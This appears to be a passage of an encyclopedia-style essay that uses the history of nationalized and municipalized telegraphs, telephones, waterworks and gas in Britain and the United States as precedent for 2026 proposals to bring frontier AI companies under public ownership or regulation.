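# Public takeover of infrastructure monopolies as precedent for governing frontier AI

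## What public takeover means and why it is proposed for AI

Public takeover means that a government acquires ownership or operating control of a private business, permanently or temporarily. It is called nationalization when a national government does it and municipalization when a city or other local government does. From the 1860s on, governments took over many of the private companies that ran telegraphs, telephones, streetcars, waterworks, gasworks and power stations. They regulated many others and in some places set up public services to compete with private companies. In 2026, politicians and commentators proposed similar steps for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that build them, such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

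On June 18, 2026, Bernie Sanders, an independent US senator from Vermont, introduced a bill to make the public half-owner of the country's largest AI companies through a one-time tax payable in stock. A commission would hold and vote the shares, according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders). He had announced the plan at the start of the month, and people on both sides immediately cited the history of utilities. *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI* (Gioino, 2026) compared the plan to the federal power projects of the 1930s, which began when only about one in ten rural Americans had electricity, and to federal control of the telephones in the First World War. *Public ownership of AI?* (Hajdari, 2026) cited the regulation of American railroads from 1887 and the French nationalization of electricity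 after the Second World War.

Opponents cited the same history. The R Street Institute, in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that a century of licensing and price control in American communications had protected monopolies and denied consumers new options. It quoted the economist Alfred Kahn, who wrote in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry comes to equate the public's interest with that of the existing companies. When a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates, this is called regulatory capture.

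These precedents are very different, though. Kahn was writing about regulated private companies. France nationalized its electricity companies, while the US government in 1918 controlled telephone companies that it did not own. The railroads stayed private in 1887 but became subject to a regulator. The failure of one arrangement is weak evidence against another, so it matters which one a proposal for AI resembles.

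### The instruments, from lightest to heaviest

Utility regulation is public control of a private firm's prices, service and access terms, and sometimes of entry into its market. Shareholders still own the company and its managers still run it. The firm often also holds a franchise, which is a government's permission to run a service, usually for a set time and on set terms. *AI as a Public Utility* (Sitaraman, 2026) shows that American law applied the idea widely, to railroads, telegraphs and banks, but also to grain elevators and blacksmiths who shod horses. Lawmakers chose these businesses by analogy, without a checklist. They were mostly services that other businesses depended on and in which competition worked badly.

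Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) list several tools besides price control that they would apply to AI. Structural separation keeps the owner of a network out of businesses that depend on that network. Nondiscrimination and open-access rules require the owner to serve everyone on similar terms, and interoperability rules require rival systems to work together. Sitaraman stresses that, besides low prices, legislators wanted companies to build networks across whole regions, including places where service was unprofitable.

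A public option is a publicly run service offered alongside private ones. Private services remain legal, and their owners keep their property. The World Economic Forum's *Public AI infrastructure* (2025) describes a public option for AI as a parallel set of AI systems that governments would build and own. Private firms have to match a good public service or lose customers. The risk is that the service is bad and the public has paid for something few people use.

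An equity stake gives the government some of a company's shares, with or without voting rights. Gioino reports a Cato Institute estimate that the US government had stakes, warrants (rights to buy shares) or special shares in 20 companies by June 2026. The best known is its stake of nearly 10% in the chipmaker Intel. According to TechSpot, that stake came without board seats, so it gives taxpayers a share of any gains but very little say in how the company is run. A golden share, by contrast, lets a government veto certain company decisions even if it owns hardly any of the company. The R Street Institute criticizes the Trump administration for using its golden share in U.S. Steel to stop the closing of an unprofitable plant in Illinois.

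R Street calls equity stakes "soft" nationalization. That term is too strong for a passive holding like the one in Intel, because the government neither owns the whole company nor controls it. The Sanders bill is a harder case, because a government with half of the voting shares could block almost anything. For stakes between these two, Mike Dolan wrote in a Reuters column, it is an open question how a government shareholder would use its influence and whether it would keep buying until it had control. The Cato Institute objects to large stakes of any sort because a government that owns part of a company is no longer only its regulator.

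The most extensive option is full takeover, in which the government acquires the whole business. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) propose this for both companies if investors abandon them. They would split each company, moving research to something like a national laboratory and computing operations to local or regional public bodies. Those bodies would own the operations and run them under strict regulation, much as they run water and electricity systems.

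That plan includes both public ownership and regulation, which are separate from each other and from operating control. Governments have combined the three in most of the possible ways. During the wartime control of American telephones, the Post Office was in charge of the companies, but private shareholders still owned them. New York did roughly the opposite with its first subway. The city paid most of the cost of the tunnels and leased them to a private operator for far less than they had cost. It did not buy out the two private subway companies until 1940.

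### Natural monopoly

The textbook argument for intervening at all is that some markets have room for only one efficient supplier. Joskow (2007), in *Regulation of Natural Monopoly*, gives the standard definition. Let C(Q) be the lowest cost at which one firm can produce a quantity Q. A market is a natural monopoly if, however two firms might divide the output into Q1 and Q2,

C(Q1 + Q2) < C(Q1) + C(Q2)

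and if this holds for every quantity that customers might want to buy. Economists call a cost function with this property subadditive. The simplest one is C(Q) = F + cQ, where F is a fixed cost and c is the cost of each further unit.

Suppose a city's reservoirs and water mains cost $90 million a year however much water flows through them, and pumping and treatment add $1 per thousand gallons. If the city uses 30 million of these thousand-gallon units a year, one company can supply them all for $90 million plus $30 million, or $4 a unit. If two companies supply 15 million units each, with their own reservoirs and mains, each spends $105 million, so the city's water costs $210 million, or $7 a unit. The extra $90 million pays for the second set of reservoirs and mains, and it stays the same however the companies divide the customers. Something similar happened in Lyon, where, Hajdari notes,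 two electricity companies competed head to head before nationalization, one selling alternating current and the other direct current.

A company alone in such a market has good reason to overcharge, because people cannot easily do without water. If it raises the price from $4 to $6 and use falls only to 28 million units, it takes in $168 million a year, spends $118 million and keeps $50 million. That profit would normally attract a rival, but a rival that laid its own mains and won half the customers at $6 would take in $84 million a year and spend $104 million, losing $20 million.

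The rival could undercut the first company and take the whole city if it could enter and leave without losing its investment, and the threat alone would hold the price down to about $4. The economists Baumol, Panzar and Willig worked out this case in 1982 under the name of contestable markets. But mains in the ground are worth very little for any other purpose, and Joskow observes that a large part of the cost of railroads and of power, telephone and water networks is sunk in this way. The established company has already spent the money and can cover its running costs at any price above $1. It can therefore respond to a newcomer with a price cut that the newcomer cannot survive, and a sensible newcomer expects this and stays out.

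Even a benevolent owner would find it hard to choose a price. Supplying another thousand gallons costs only $1, so any higher price discourages some use that would be worth its cost. But at $1, the company never recovers the $90 million cost of the mains. Either customers pay for the mains through a price of $4, or taxpayers pay for them through a subsidy.

Natural monopoly is defined by costs, not by the number of firms in a market. Two firms may survive in a natural monopoly, but their total cost is higher than one firm's would be. A market can also stop being a natural monopoly as output grows. In one of Joskow's examples, a firm's cost of producing output Q is 1 + Q². Expansion eventually becomes expensive, so one firm is cheaper than two only until output reaches the square root of 2, about 1.4. The existence of a natural monopoly also does not determine the policy response, so public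 ownership needs further argument. American antitrust law does not forbid a company to have a monopoly, and from the late nineteenth century the usual American response was to regulate prices and entry.

AI developers also have a large fixed cost and a much smaller cost per use. Training a frontier model requires an enormous computation over text and other data, run on thousands of specialized chips. The developer then sells access to the model by subscription or by the amount of text processed. Unlike a water main, a model loses its value within months, when a newer one appears, as Schneier and Sanders point out. Whether AI is a natural monopoly is disputed, and Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that it is not.

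### Four explanations of public ownership

Natural monopoly does not explain every government takeover. New York once had dozens of competing bus and streetcar lines, and they also became publicly owned. Glaeser's *Public Ownership in the American City* (2001) weighs four explanations, which lead to different predictions about what governments will take over and what will follow.

If cities took over services because of natural monopoly, they should have bought the ones with large fixed networks and left buses in private hands, and prices should then have fallen from monopoly levels. This explanation fits water supply and subways reasonably well, but not surface transit.

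Another explanation, which Glaeser takes from a 1997 paper by Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, concerns quality. An owner who keeps the profits gains from every saving, including savings that make the service worse in ways a contract failed to rule out. A public manager on a fixed salary has little reason to economize. This weak incentive is usually a criticism of public enterprise, but here it helps protect quality. Public ownership should then appear where quality matters a great deal and outsiders cannot easily check it. Fire brigades fit this description better than street cleaning does, because anybody can see a dirty street, while a brigade's failings come to light only when something burns. The same weak incentive should also mean less effort and fewer new ideas.

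Politicians may want public ownership because it gives them jobs to hand out. George Washington Plunkitt, of the Tammany Hall political machine in New York, liked the idea of city ownership of railroads and gasworks because of the "thousands of new places" it would create for Tammany's workers. If patronage is the motive, we should find padded payrolls, wages above the market rate, financial losses, and party machines and unions among the supporters. Glaeser has some sympathy with this view but adds that it leaves out the many reformers who campaigned for public ownership and had no jobs to gain from it.

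His own addition is bribery. A streetcar or gas company needs something that only the city can supply, the use of the streets, and each dollar it saves on that is a dollar of profit. It therefore gains by bribing officials (the evidence that companies did so is strongest for streetcars). A public manager who does not share in the profits will not risk prison to increase them. But public ownership brings a corruption of its own, because the manager can overpay the workforce and take the favor back in kickbacks or campaign work. In simplified notation, taxpayers lose

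- under private ownership, (true cost of street space − price the company pays) × space used;
- under public ownership, (wage paid − market wage) × labor used.

Public ownership becomes the better choice once a business uses enough public property. The threshold is higher if the business also needs many workers, and lower if corrupt bargains with a large workforce are hard to strike. A similar trade-off applies to firms that sell to the government, such as street-cleaning contractors. Takeovers should therefore follow franchise scandals, and the case for them should weaken as the police and the press get better at catching bribery. Glaeser thinks the case has weakened in the United States for this reason.

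Glaeser also considers regulation as a cure for bribery. A cap on profits leaves a company with less to gain from bribery, but it also gives the company a reason to capture the regulator, or to hide profits by overpaying a supplier it owns. He claims that corruption was a sizable cause of public ownership in almost every service, though least so in water. He does not claim that it was the main cause in any of them.

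### What to ask of each takeover

We can compare takeovers across industries and centuries by asking the same questions about each, starting with what triggered it. A government that steps in after a bankruptcy is in a different position from one that steps in because profits are too high. The AI proposals differ on this point. Senator Sanders would take a half stake in companies that investors value in the trillions, whereas Schneier and Nathan Sanders would wait for investors to give up.

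Public takeovers differ in how the price is set and who runs the service afterward. The owners may get the market value of their shares, the cost of the physical plant, some multiple of past profits, or nothing. In the United States, the Constitution requires the government to pay owners just compensation when it takes private property for public use. After the takeover, the people in charge may answer to a minister, a city council, an independent board or a private operator's shareholders.

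A takeover's results include its effects on price, reach (the places and people with service), quality and innovation. Each has to be assessed separately, since a public operator might bring cheap service to every village and still be slow to adopt new equipment. Takeovers also differ in how they end. The American telephone companies returned to private hands after about a year, while New York has kept its subways since 1940.

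## The British telegraph and telephone, 1868–1912

The British government bought the country's private telegraph companies in 1870 and its main private telephone company in 1912. The first purchase largely determined the second. Parliament had given the Post Office, a government department, a monopoly on sending messages by electricity, and in 1880 a court ruled that the monopoly covered the telephone. For the next three decades the Post Office decided who could run telephones, where and for how long, while it owned the telegraph business that telephones were displacing.

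Victorian governments nationalized very little. When people complained about gas or water, their city might buy the company, and when they complained about railways, Parliament added regulations. The economic historian James Foreman-Peck, in a chapter of Harvey's *Business History* (1989), calls the telegraph "a curious exception".

### The case for purchase

In 1861 two companies, the Electric and International and the British and Irish Magnetic, carried most British telegrams and charged by distance. That year a newcomer, the United Kingdom Telegraph Company, offered to send 20 words anywhere on its lines for a shilling. The Electric cut its prices at nearly 200 places, but only where it faced competition, and the older companies went to court to stop the newcomer from putting up poles along public roads. None of the three could make a profit at the shilling rate. In 1865 they agreed on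 a common tariff of 1s. for up to 100 miles, 1s. 6d. for up to 200 and 2s. for longer distances. As Foreman-Peck recounts, the newcomer also had to announce in each town it served that the uniform shilling rate had failed.

Chambers of commerce, led by Edinburgh's, had been asking for state purchase since 1856, and they now pressed harder. They complained that telegrams were expensive and often late or inaccurate, and that many towns had no convenient office. Newspapers objected to the companies' news bureau, which sent subscribers about 4,000 words a day, or 6,000 when Parliament was sitting. According to Meyer (1907), in *The British State Telegraphs*, newspaper proprietors admitted that the bureau's price was reasonable, but they wanted to choose their own news. Hugo Meyer was an American economist who wrote after campaigns for a postal telegraph in his own country had failed. He meant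 his history as a warning against public ownership, so his figures are more useful than his judgments.

In September 1865 the Postmaster General asked Frank Scudamore, a senior Post Office official, whether the department should run the telegraphs. Scudamore recommended purchase in July 1866 and became the scheme's planner, forecaster and chief witness. He proposed a uniform rate of a shilling for 20 words and expected to halve it within two or three years. He also wanted a telegraph office in every post office that issued money orders, which would more than double the number of telegraph offices per head. He expected this to be cheap because the buildings and staff were already there.

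Much of his evidence came from Belgium and Switzerland, where the state already ran the telegraph. In 1866 Belgium sent one telegram for every 37 letters, Switzerland one for every 69 and the United Kingdom one for every 121. Meyer objected that the British simply wrote more letters. He compared telegrams with population instead, and found one for every 3.75 inhabitants in Switzerland, 4.25 in Belgium and 5.3 in the United Kingdom. (Meyer's figures for letters are inconsistent with these. At five letters per Belgian, one telegram per 37 letters makes one for about every seven Belgians.) Relative to population, Britain was still behind Belgium, but by much less than the threefold gap in their letter ratios.

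Scudamore also argued that low prices created new customers. When Belgium cut its inland charge by a third in 1863, traffic rose by 80%. When it then halved the charge, traffic rose by 85%. The first cut should have raised revenue by about 20% (0.67 × 1.80 = 1.2), but the second should have reduced it by about 7% (0.5 × 1.85 = 0.93), even though the state was carrying nearly twice as many telegrams. By 1866 an inland telegram cost the Belgian state about 9d. and earned about 6d. Foreign messages kept the system in profit, especially those crossing Belgium between other countries, which cost less than 4d. to relay and earned about 14d. The Swiss also lost money on inland telegrams and made it back on foreign ones. Scudamore was proposing cheap inland telegrams, which lost money in both countries.

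Scudamore's other argument was that competition wasted money because rival companies ran lines between the same towns, which is the case for treating the telegraph as a natural monopoly. But he could identify only about 2,000 redundant miles of line out of 16,000, and 300 to 350 redundant offices out of 2,040. Foreman-Peck takes the waste more seriously, because offices clustered together and each handled few messages. He thinks the companies' price cartel was less efficient than a merger would have been.

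The companies offered to merge and suggested that Parliament fix maximum charges for the merged company and let it raise dividends above a set limit only if it also cut its prices. Some gas and water companies already worked under such rules. This would have regulated a private monopoly as a utility, and it might have answered most of the complaints, but the leaders of both parties had already committed to a government purchase.

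### The price

When the government introduced its bill in April 1868, an election was coming and it was eager to settle with its opponents. It first offered the companies the money they had invested, about £2.3 million, plus allowances for growth and for compulsory sale. (Meyer gives sums in dollars, at about five to the pound.) The companies refused this offer, and also refused the highest stock-market price of their shares plus an allowance for future profits. They accepted "twenty years' purchase", or twenty times the profit of the year to June 30, 1868. Before investors began to bet on a state purchase, the Electric's shares had never sold for more than 14 times the yearly dividend.

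Scudamore defended the price by pointing out that profits were growing by at least 10% a year. If this year's profit is P, waiting a year and paying only nineteen times profit would cost 19 × 1.1P, or 20.9P. Waiting four years and paying sixteen times profit would cost 23.4P. His argument holds only if the growth continues. George Goschen, a banker on the parliamentary committee, thought it could not, because a business returning 15% would attract competitors content with 10%. The state could remove that danger by making competition illegal, but the companies could not, so they were selling at a price based on protection from competition that they did not have.

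Goschen had to do much of the questioning himself because no opposing lawyers remained to cross-examine Scudamore. Some 25 to 30 interests had petitioned against the bill, but the government settled with nearly all of them while the committee was at work.

Much of the danger came from the railways' rights. The telegraph companies had put most of their wires on railway land, under leases with an average of 23.7 years to run. When a lease ended, the railway could demand a higher rent, or remove the wires and run its own telegraph. The government was paying the telegraph companies for profits that partly depended on these leases, and would also have to pay the railways for what they could have earned after the leases expired. Scudamore admitted that he had not known the terms of the leases when the bill passed its second reading. In 1869 the Postmaster General put the railways' claims at £700,000.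 The last claim was not settled until 1879. Meyer could find no official total, but he inferred from later testimony that the railways received £2 million or slightly more.

Parliament authorized the purchase in 1868 but delayed it until the money had been voted. In 1869 a new government asked for £7 million and a monopoly. Scudamore had said a year earlier that the state should not have a monopoly. He now argued that the Post Office would be building unprofitable lines to small places, and that a private rival could ruin it by serving only the large cities. The companies had used the same argument for their merger. The new chancellor, Robert Lowe, disclaimed responsibility for the "immense price", but he considered the bargain too far advanced to abandon. The Post Office took over the telegraph lines on February 5, 1870.

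| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Payments to telegraph companies and railways | £6 million at most | about £8 million |
| Railways' share of this | £700,000 | about £2 million |
| Rearranging and extending the network | £200,000, then £300,000 | £1.7 million by 1873 |
| Telegrams in the first year | 7.5 to 11.65 million | 9.85 million |
| Running costs as a share of revenue | 51% to 56% | 92.5% on average to 1901 |
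| Yearly surplus before interest | £203,000 to £358,000 | below the lower figure in 23 of 36 years |

Scudamore predicted demand correctly but got almost every cost wrong. He assumed that each new place would need three-quarters of a mile of line, but the Post Office found that each needed about three miles. The mistake was avoidable, since the economist William Stanley Jevons, who supported the purchase, had estimated in 1867 that improvements and extensions would cost £2.5 million.

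### Companies that expected to be bought

A company that expects the state to buy it has little reason to build. The Electric had 9,306 miles of line in 1865 and 10,007 in 1867, and it added none in 1868. The United Kingdom company grew from 305 miles to 1,672 in four years, but added only 20 in the next three. Scudamore himself wrote of the companies' "very natural reluctance" to extend their systems while the government was considering purchase. The Electric's dividend rose from 8% in 1864 to 10% in 1866. Foreman-Peck attributes part of the higher profits to lower spending on maintenance and to the end of expansion after 1866, when the nationalization debate began.

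The cartel, as well as the prospect of purchase, contributed to the United Kingdom company's standstill. Under the truce that ended the price war in September 1864, the company had promised the Electric not to extend its lines for two years. But the cartel does not explain why the standstill continued after 1866, or why the companies let existing wires decay.

The price formula made this worse. The price was twenty times one year's profit, so each pound that a company left unspent on repairs that year could add £20 to what it received. The government could protect itself only by having accountants examine the books. The companies claimed about £7 million, and a committee of Post Office officials reduced this to £5.7 million. According to Meyer, the price made full allowance for the decay of the plant in 1868 and 1869, which cost over £500,000 to repair. But the public still waited several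 years for extensions, and Scudamore's report cited the towns that went without a telegraph in those years as evidence against private ownership.

### The service after 1870

The Post Office gave the chambers of commerce most of what they had wanted. The companies had 2,155 offices in 1869, and by 1874 the Post Office had 3,756, not counting those at railway stations. London went from 95 offices to 334 in about a year. In February 1872 officials examined 7,000 telegrams from the large cities and found that they cost about 1s. 1½d. on average, compared with about 2s. 2d. at the companies' rates.

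Traffic rose from an estimated 6.5 million telegrams in 1869 to 26.5 million in 1879–80 and 90 million in 1899–1900. Public ownership was not the only cause of this growth. The companies' traffic had grown by about 16% a year between 1855 and 1866, and at that rate it would have reached about 30 million by 1880. But growth usually slows as a business gets larger, so some of the increase probably came from the lower price and the new offices. The Post Office also kept up with technology. In 1870 a wire could carry one message at a time, at up to 80 words a minute. By 1895 the best systems carried six at a time, and the standard speed on some circuits was 400 words a minute.

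The Post Office did not extend the telegraph to every village. In 1873 the Treasury, alarmed by the cost, ended the rule that any place with a money-order office was entitled to a telegraph. After that, local people had to guarantee the costs of any new telegraph office that the Treasury expected to lose money. Places that already had a telegraph kept it. In 1876 Catrine in Ayrshire, with 2,000 people, still had no telegraph, while Tarbolton in the same county, with 500, did.

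Newspapers had asked for and received a special tariff. They paid a shilling for 100 words at night or 75 words by day, and 2d. for each further address to which the Post Office sent the same text. If twenty newspapers shared a 100-word night report, they paid 4s. 2d. in total, or 2½d. each. Scudamore had tried to limit the 2d. rate to copies delivered within one town, since a copy for another town might have to go out over another wire. He gave way because the newspapers could have delayed the telegraph bill or even, in Meyer's opinion, defeated it. The press traffic did not cover its running costs, so decades later the Post Office was still losing money on the tariff that had secured the newspapers' support.

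### Why the telegraphs lost money

People often blamed the deficit on the purchase price, which is partly right for the early years. If the government had paid fourteen times profits instead of twenty, it would have saved about £1.7 million, or about £56,000 a year in interest at 3.25%. In 1876 the telegraphs' surplus fell £83,000 short of the interest on the debt, so the high price could account for two-thirds of the shortfall.

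The inflated purchase price explains little of the telegraphs' later losses. By 1880–81 the telegraphs were earning about £450,000 a year before interest, against interest of £326,000, so they were paying for themselves even at that price. From 1892–93 their revenue usually failed to cover even their running costs, which did not depend on the purchase price. They lost about £170,000 before interest in 1901–02 and about £306,000 in 1903–04.

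Two decisions in the House of Commons did much of the financial damage. One came in 1883, when Charles Cameron, a Glasgow MP, persuaded the House to order a sixpenny telegram against the government's wishes. He regarded any profit on telegrams as a tax on communication. He also calculated that the average office handled only 14 telegrams a day, about half an hour's work, and concluded that the system could take far more traffic at little extra cost. But the spare capacity was in the villages. The wires between the large cities were nearly full, and the Post Office had to spend £500,000 on new ones and hire 1,202 telegraphists and learners. The new rate, sixpence for 12 words, began in October 1885. In the two years after the last full year at the old rate, traffic rose by half and the surplus fell from £274,000 to £88,000.

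The surplus then recovered to £290,000 by 1889–90, so the cheap tariff would not necessarily have ruined the telegraphs on its own. Wages were the other cause. Parliament had given Post Office workers the vote in 1868, the same year it authorized the purchase, and William Gladstone had warned then that an organized public service might put pressure on MPs. Between 1880–81 and 1884–85 the wage bill rose by £220,000 and revenue by only £150,000. In the 1890s wages rose again, both in total and per telegram. The telegraph clerks' own president estimated that nearly 450 of the 670 MPs elected in 1906 had promised to support an inquiry into Post Office pay. This resembles the danger Glaeser describes, in which public managers overpay workers who can reward them with votes.

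Meyer concludes from this that only the need to make money produces good management. But he tells the story almost entirely from the taxpayer's side. In the early 1870s the telegraphs' surplus fell about £130,000 a year short of the interest on the capital invested in them. But customers were paying about a shilling less per telegram than the private companies had charged. On just the 6.5 million telegrams a year that people were already sending in 1869, that saved them around £340,000 a year. A loss in the accounts is therefore a poor measure of whether the public gained. This does not show that purchase was the best choice, since a regulated private monopoly might have achieved some of the same saving without the deficit.

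Foreman-Peck's verdict is more balanced than Meyer's. He writes that nationalization spread the service and greatly increased its use, but that neither the private nor the state system was especially satisfactory. A Treasury committee investigated the deficit in 1875 but did not reduce it. Hemmeon observes in *The History of the British Post Office* that the Post Office could absorb the losses because its letters were so profitable. By the end of the century, telegraph traffic had also stopped growing and customers were turning to the telephone.

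### The telephone under the telegraph monopoly

Inventors demonstrated Alexander Graham Bell's telephone in London in 1877–78, and private companies soon opened exchanges. The Post Office sued one of them, the Edison Telephone Company of London, for infringing its telegraph monopoly. The company argued that a telephone was not a telegraph because it carried the speaker's voice, and that Parliament could not have meant to include a device that nobody had yet invented. In December 1880 the High Court ruled for the Post Office because the Telegraph Acts covered messages sent by electric signals along a wire, and the judges decided that a telephone call was such a message.

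The Post Office licensed private telephone companies in return for a tenth of their receipts, rather than building a national system or leaving the field to them. It kept the power to run telephones itself. The first licences confined the companies to local areas, so a subscriber who wanted to reach another city still had to send a telegram. According to Hemmeon, the department made a "feeble attempt" to set up its own exchanges, then dropped the limits because of public discontent. The companies could connect cities from 1884, but they still had difficulty getting permission to run wires across other people's land.

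Over the next decade the National Telephone Company absorbed most of its private rivals and began to compete with the telegraph over long distances. The Post Office responded by buying the trunk lines between cities, a transfer completed in 1896, while the company kept its local exchanges. Telegrams between large cities had always been the most profitable, and the Post Office now owned both the telegraph and telephone lines on those routes.

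The telephone company's royalties covered most of the Post Office's losses on the telegraphs. From 1892–93 to 1905–06, the telegraphs' running costs exceeded their own revenue by about £2 million. According to Meyer, the Post Office counted the royalties, which came to £1.7 million over the same period, as telegraph revenue.

Some cities wanted competition with the company, and from 1899 the government allowed a few, including Glasgow, Hull, Brighton and Portsmouth, to open municipal exchanges. The Post Office already licensed the company, collected tax from it and owned its long-distance lines, and it now opened exchanges in London to compete with it there. Most of the municipal systems were small and were soon sold to the Post Office or the company, but Hull kept its own telephone service long after the rest of the network had passed to the state.

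### The transfer of 1912

The company's licence ended on December 31, 1911, and everyone involved had known the date for decades. An operator with a fixed end date has less reason to invest as the date approaches. Suppose a telephone exchange costs £10,000, lasts 20 years and earns £1,000 a year after running costs. An exchange that opens at the start of 1892 earns £20,000 before the licence expires, but one that opens at the start of 1906 earns only £6,000, so a company that expects no compensation will not build it.

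A 1905 agreement reduced this problem. The state would buy the company's plant when the licence ended, paying for the value of the plant itself but not for future profits. In the example, the 1906 exchange would have 14 of its 20 years left, so the company might receive about £7,000 for it, and building it would make sense again. The company would still get nothing for spending that left no plant behind, such as covering several years of losses while people in a new district got used to telephones.

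The two British purchases therefore gave the owners opposite incentives for maintenance. The 1868 price depended on profits, so it rewarded a company for letting its wires decay. The 1905 terms rewarded a company for keeping its plant in good condition, and perhaps for installing too much of it, but they made new customers worth less to the company every year.

The terms of the telephone purchase were also much cheaper for the government than those of the telegraph purchase. The Post Office took over the exchanges on January 1, 1912, and the Railway and Canal Commission then arbitrated their value. The company claimed about £21 million, and the commission awarded about £12.5 million, or 60% of the claim. The main telegraph companies, by contrast, had received more than twice their share capital.

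### Ownership and telephone growth in Europe

Most of Europe brought the telephone into public ownership sooner than Britain did. Private companies started the service in most countries other than Germany, and governments took over nearly all of these companies in the 1880s and 1890s. According to the encyclopedia entry *Telephones*, the state administrations then often held back the new networks to protect their investments in the telegraph. By 1914 the United States had nearly 100 telephones per thousand people. The handbook *Sweden* gives the 1913 figures per thousand as 42 in Denmark, 39 in Sweden, 31 in Norway, 23 in Switzerland, 19 in Germany, 16 in Great Britain and 7 in France.

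These figures do not separate the effect of ownership from the effects of wealth or geography. *Returning to Victorian Competition, Ownership, and Regulation* (Wallsten, 2005) tries to do so by comparing countries with state monopolies, competing telephone providers, or private companies under restrictive concessions. An earlier version, *Ringing in the 20th Century* (Wallsten, 2001), describes the data, which cover countries around the world in 1913 and European countries from 1892 to 1914. Wallsten controlled for income per head and, where possible, for anything about a country that stayed the same throughout the period, such as its terrain, and for changes common to all countries in a given year, such as cheaper equipment. With the last two controls in place, the estimate comes mostly from comparing what happened in a country when its arrangements changed with what happened in other countries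 in the same years.

Wallsten found substantially fewer telephones per person and higher long-distance prices under state monopolies than under private provision. This held even when he compared state monopolies with private ones, so the lack of competition was not the whole explanation. Rural service was also worse under state monopolies, although serving unprofitable places was one of the main arguments for public ownership. Countries did best where several providers competed and the government did not threaten to take their assets. Telephones were fewer and prices higher where a licence gave the state the right to take a company's assets, as one would expect if companies were reluctant to build networks they might lose.

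He also found that state control of telephones depended mainly on the state's involvement in the telegraph. This makes it less likely that governments took over telephones because private companies were failing. It does not rule out other differences between governments. For example, a government that tolerated competing telephone companies may have been friendlier to new businesses in general, and its attitude may have changed over time in ways that country effects do not control for.

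Britain's 16 telephones per thousand people are weak evidence about public operation, because the Post Office had owned the local exchanges for only about a year. A private company had built most of that network under a licence with a known end date, while competing with its own regulator. Switzerland and Germany, where the state ran the telephones, both had more per person.

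## Waterworks and gas

Local governments took over water earlier and more completely than any other utility. In the United States, they owned 43% of waterworks in 1890, 53% in 1896 and 70% in 1924 (Cutler and Miller, *Water, Water Everywhere*, 2006). They owned 0.9% of gas companies in 1890 and less than 10% in every count up to 1920. Water and gas both reach customers through pipes under the streets, so natural monopoly alone cannot explain the difference.

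Most of the new public waterworks were not takeovers. Glaeser counts 22 American cities that bought private waterworks between 1880 and 1903. From 1880 to 1896 alone, the number of public systems rose from 293 to 1,690, so most places with new public systems must have built their own. The number of private waterworks also rose, from 306 to 1,490.

### What private water companies left undone

New York first relied on a private company for its water supply. The Manhattan Company's charter of 1799 required it to supply "pure and wholesome" water within ten years to everyone who wanted it. But the politician Aaron Burr had slipped in a clause that let the company use spare capital for other business, and it put most of its effort into a bank. It drew its water from wells in Manhattan because that was cheaper than bringing in river water from the mainland. In the early 1830s a city committee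 found that the company's water reached only a third of the built-up area. The city then built the Croton Aqueduct for $11.5 million. When the aqueduct opened in 1842, the company lost its customers, and the city never paid the company for its water rights.

Boston's private Aqueduct Corporation served only about 800 families. It paid no dividend for twelve years and then earned its shareholders about 4% a year. A fire in 1825 destroyed 53 houses and stores and started a debate about a larger supply that lasted more than twenty years. Voters rejected a municipal system in 1845, after supporters of the private companies had campaigned against it. The city brought in lake water in 1848 and bought the old company for $45,000 in 1851. The mayor had planned to offer $100,000, but councillors knew that the company had no other buyer. The British government paid telegraph shareholders twenty times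 their yearly profit because it negotiated before it had any lines of its own, whereas Boston had already built a rival system.

Private companies built small systems because they could charge for only part of what a large one was worth. A household pays for the water it uses, but full mains also protect its neighbors from fire and infection. Croton's revenue took about thirty years to cover its costs, including its debt, and Philadelphia's public waterworks regularly ran at a loss. A city could make up such losses by taxing the property that the water protected.

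New York could also have subsidized a company to do the same work. Glaeser thinks that after the Manhattan Company, no sensible politician would have trusted a private entrepreneur with $11.5 million. He considers bad water a smaller danger than the company finding a semi-legitimate way to steal the money.

The long life of the pipes made private supply even harder. According to *Regime Change and Corruption* (Troesken 2006), distribution pipes lasted 50 to 100 years, while utility franchises typically ran for 20 to 50. Once the pipes were in the ground, a city could force prices down, or use taxes and regulations to lower the price of buying the company. About a third of cities' attempts to take over private water companies in the early twentieth century ended in court. The risk of such treatment probably discouraged investment, but gas companies faced it too and mostly stayed private.

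Cutler and Miller think public ownership spread so quickly after 1890 because cities became better able to borrow. Fires and epidemics don't explain the timing, since they were much older, and people had linked dirty water with disease long before the discovery of bacteria. In 1915 a city's waterworks were typically worth more than its annual revenue. The biggest cities could already borrow on that scale before the Civil War, but smaller ones could not. After the financial panic of 1873, when cities defaulted on about a fifth of their debts, states limited municipal borrowing. The public share of waterworks then fell from 49% in 1880 to 43% in 1890, its only decline of the century. States later exempted waterworks from the limits, and investors came to regard city bonds as very safe.

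In New England, the one region with good figures, interest rates on city bonds stayed fairly low while debts grew. This suggests that lenders had become more willing to lend, since rates should have risen if cities had only wanted to borrow more. But the size of the investment cannot explain why private companies stayed out of waterworks, because private railroads raised much larger sums. Much of the value of a waterworks went to people who were not buying water, whereas railroads could charge for most of what they supplied.

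### Birmingham buys its gas and water

British towns often bought their gas companies as well. The best-known case is Birmingham, where Joseph Chamberlain became mayor in 1873. He believed that local monopolies should belong to the people's representatives, and he persuaded the council to buy the gas companies and then the waterworks.

Two gas companies served Birmingham and dug up the same streets. In 1875 the council agreed to buy both for about £1.95 million, and it ran them for profit. The town owned little property that brought in rent, so Chamberlain wanted income besides the rates, the local property tax. The gasworks made £34,000 in their first year. Gas profits later helped pay for a museum and art gallery, which opened in 1885 above the gas department's offices. Customers still paid a monopoly more than the gas cost, but the surplus now went to the town.

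The council took over the waterworks in 1876 for £1.35 million. About half the population still depended on wells, many of them polluted with sewage, and the company's piped supply was intermittent. Chamberlain told a parliamentary committee that the council did not intend to profit from water and would get its return in the comfort and health of the town. In the 1870s mainly businesses and better-off households bought gas, and people who went without it did not harm their neighbors. But a family that could not afford piped water had to use wells, and could spread the diseases it caught from them.

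The gas purchase succeeded as a business almost at once. The water purchase is harder to judge, because the council was also clearing slums and improving drains, and death rates were falling in other British cities. The water purchase's largest result came decades later, in 1904, when the city began to receive water from new reservoirs in the Elan Valley in Wales through an aqueduct more than 70 miles long.

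### Quality that a contract cannot specify

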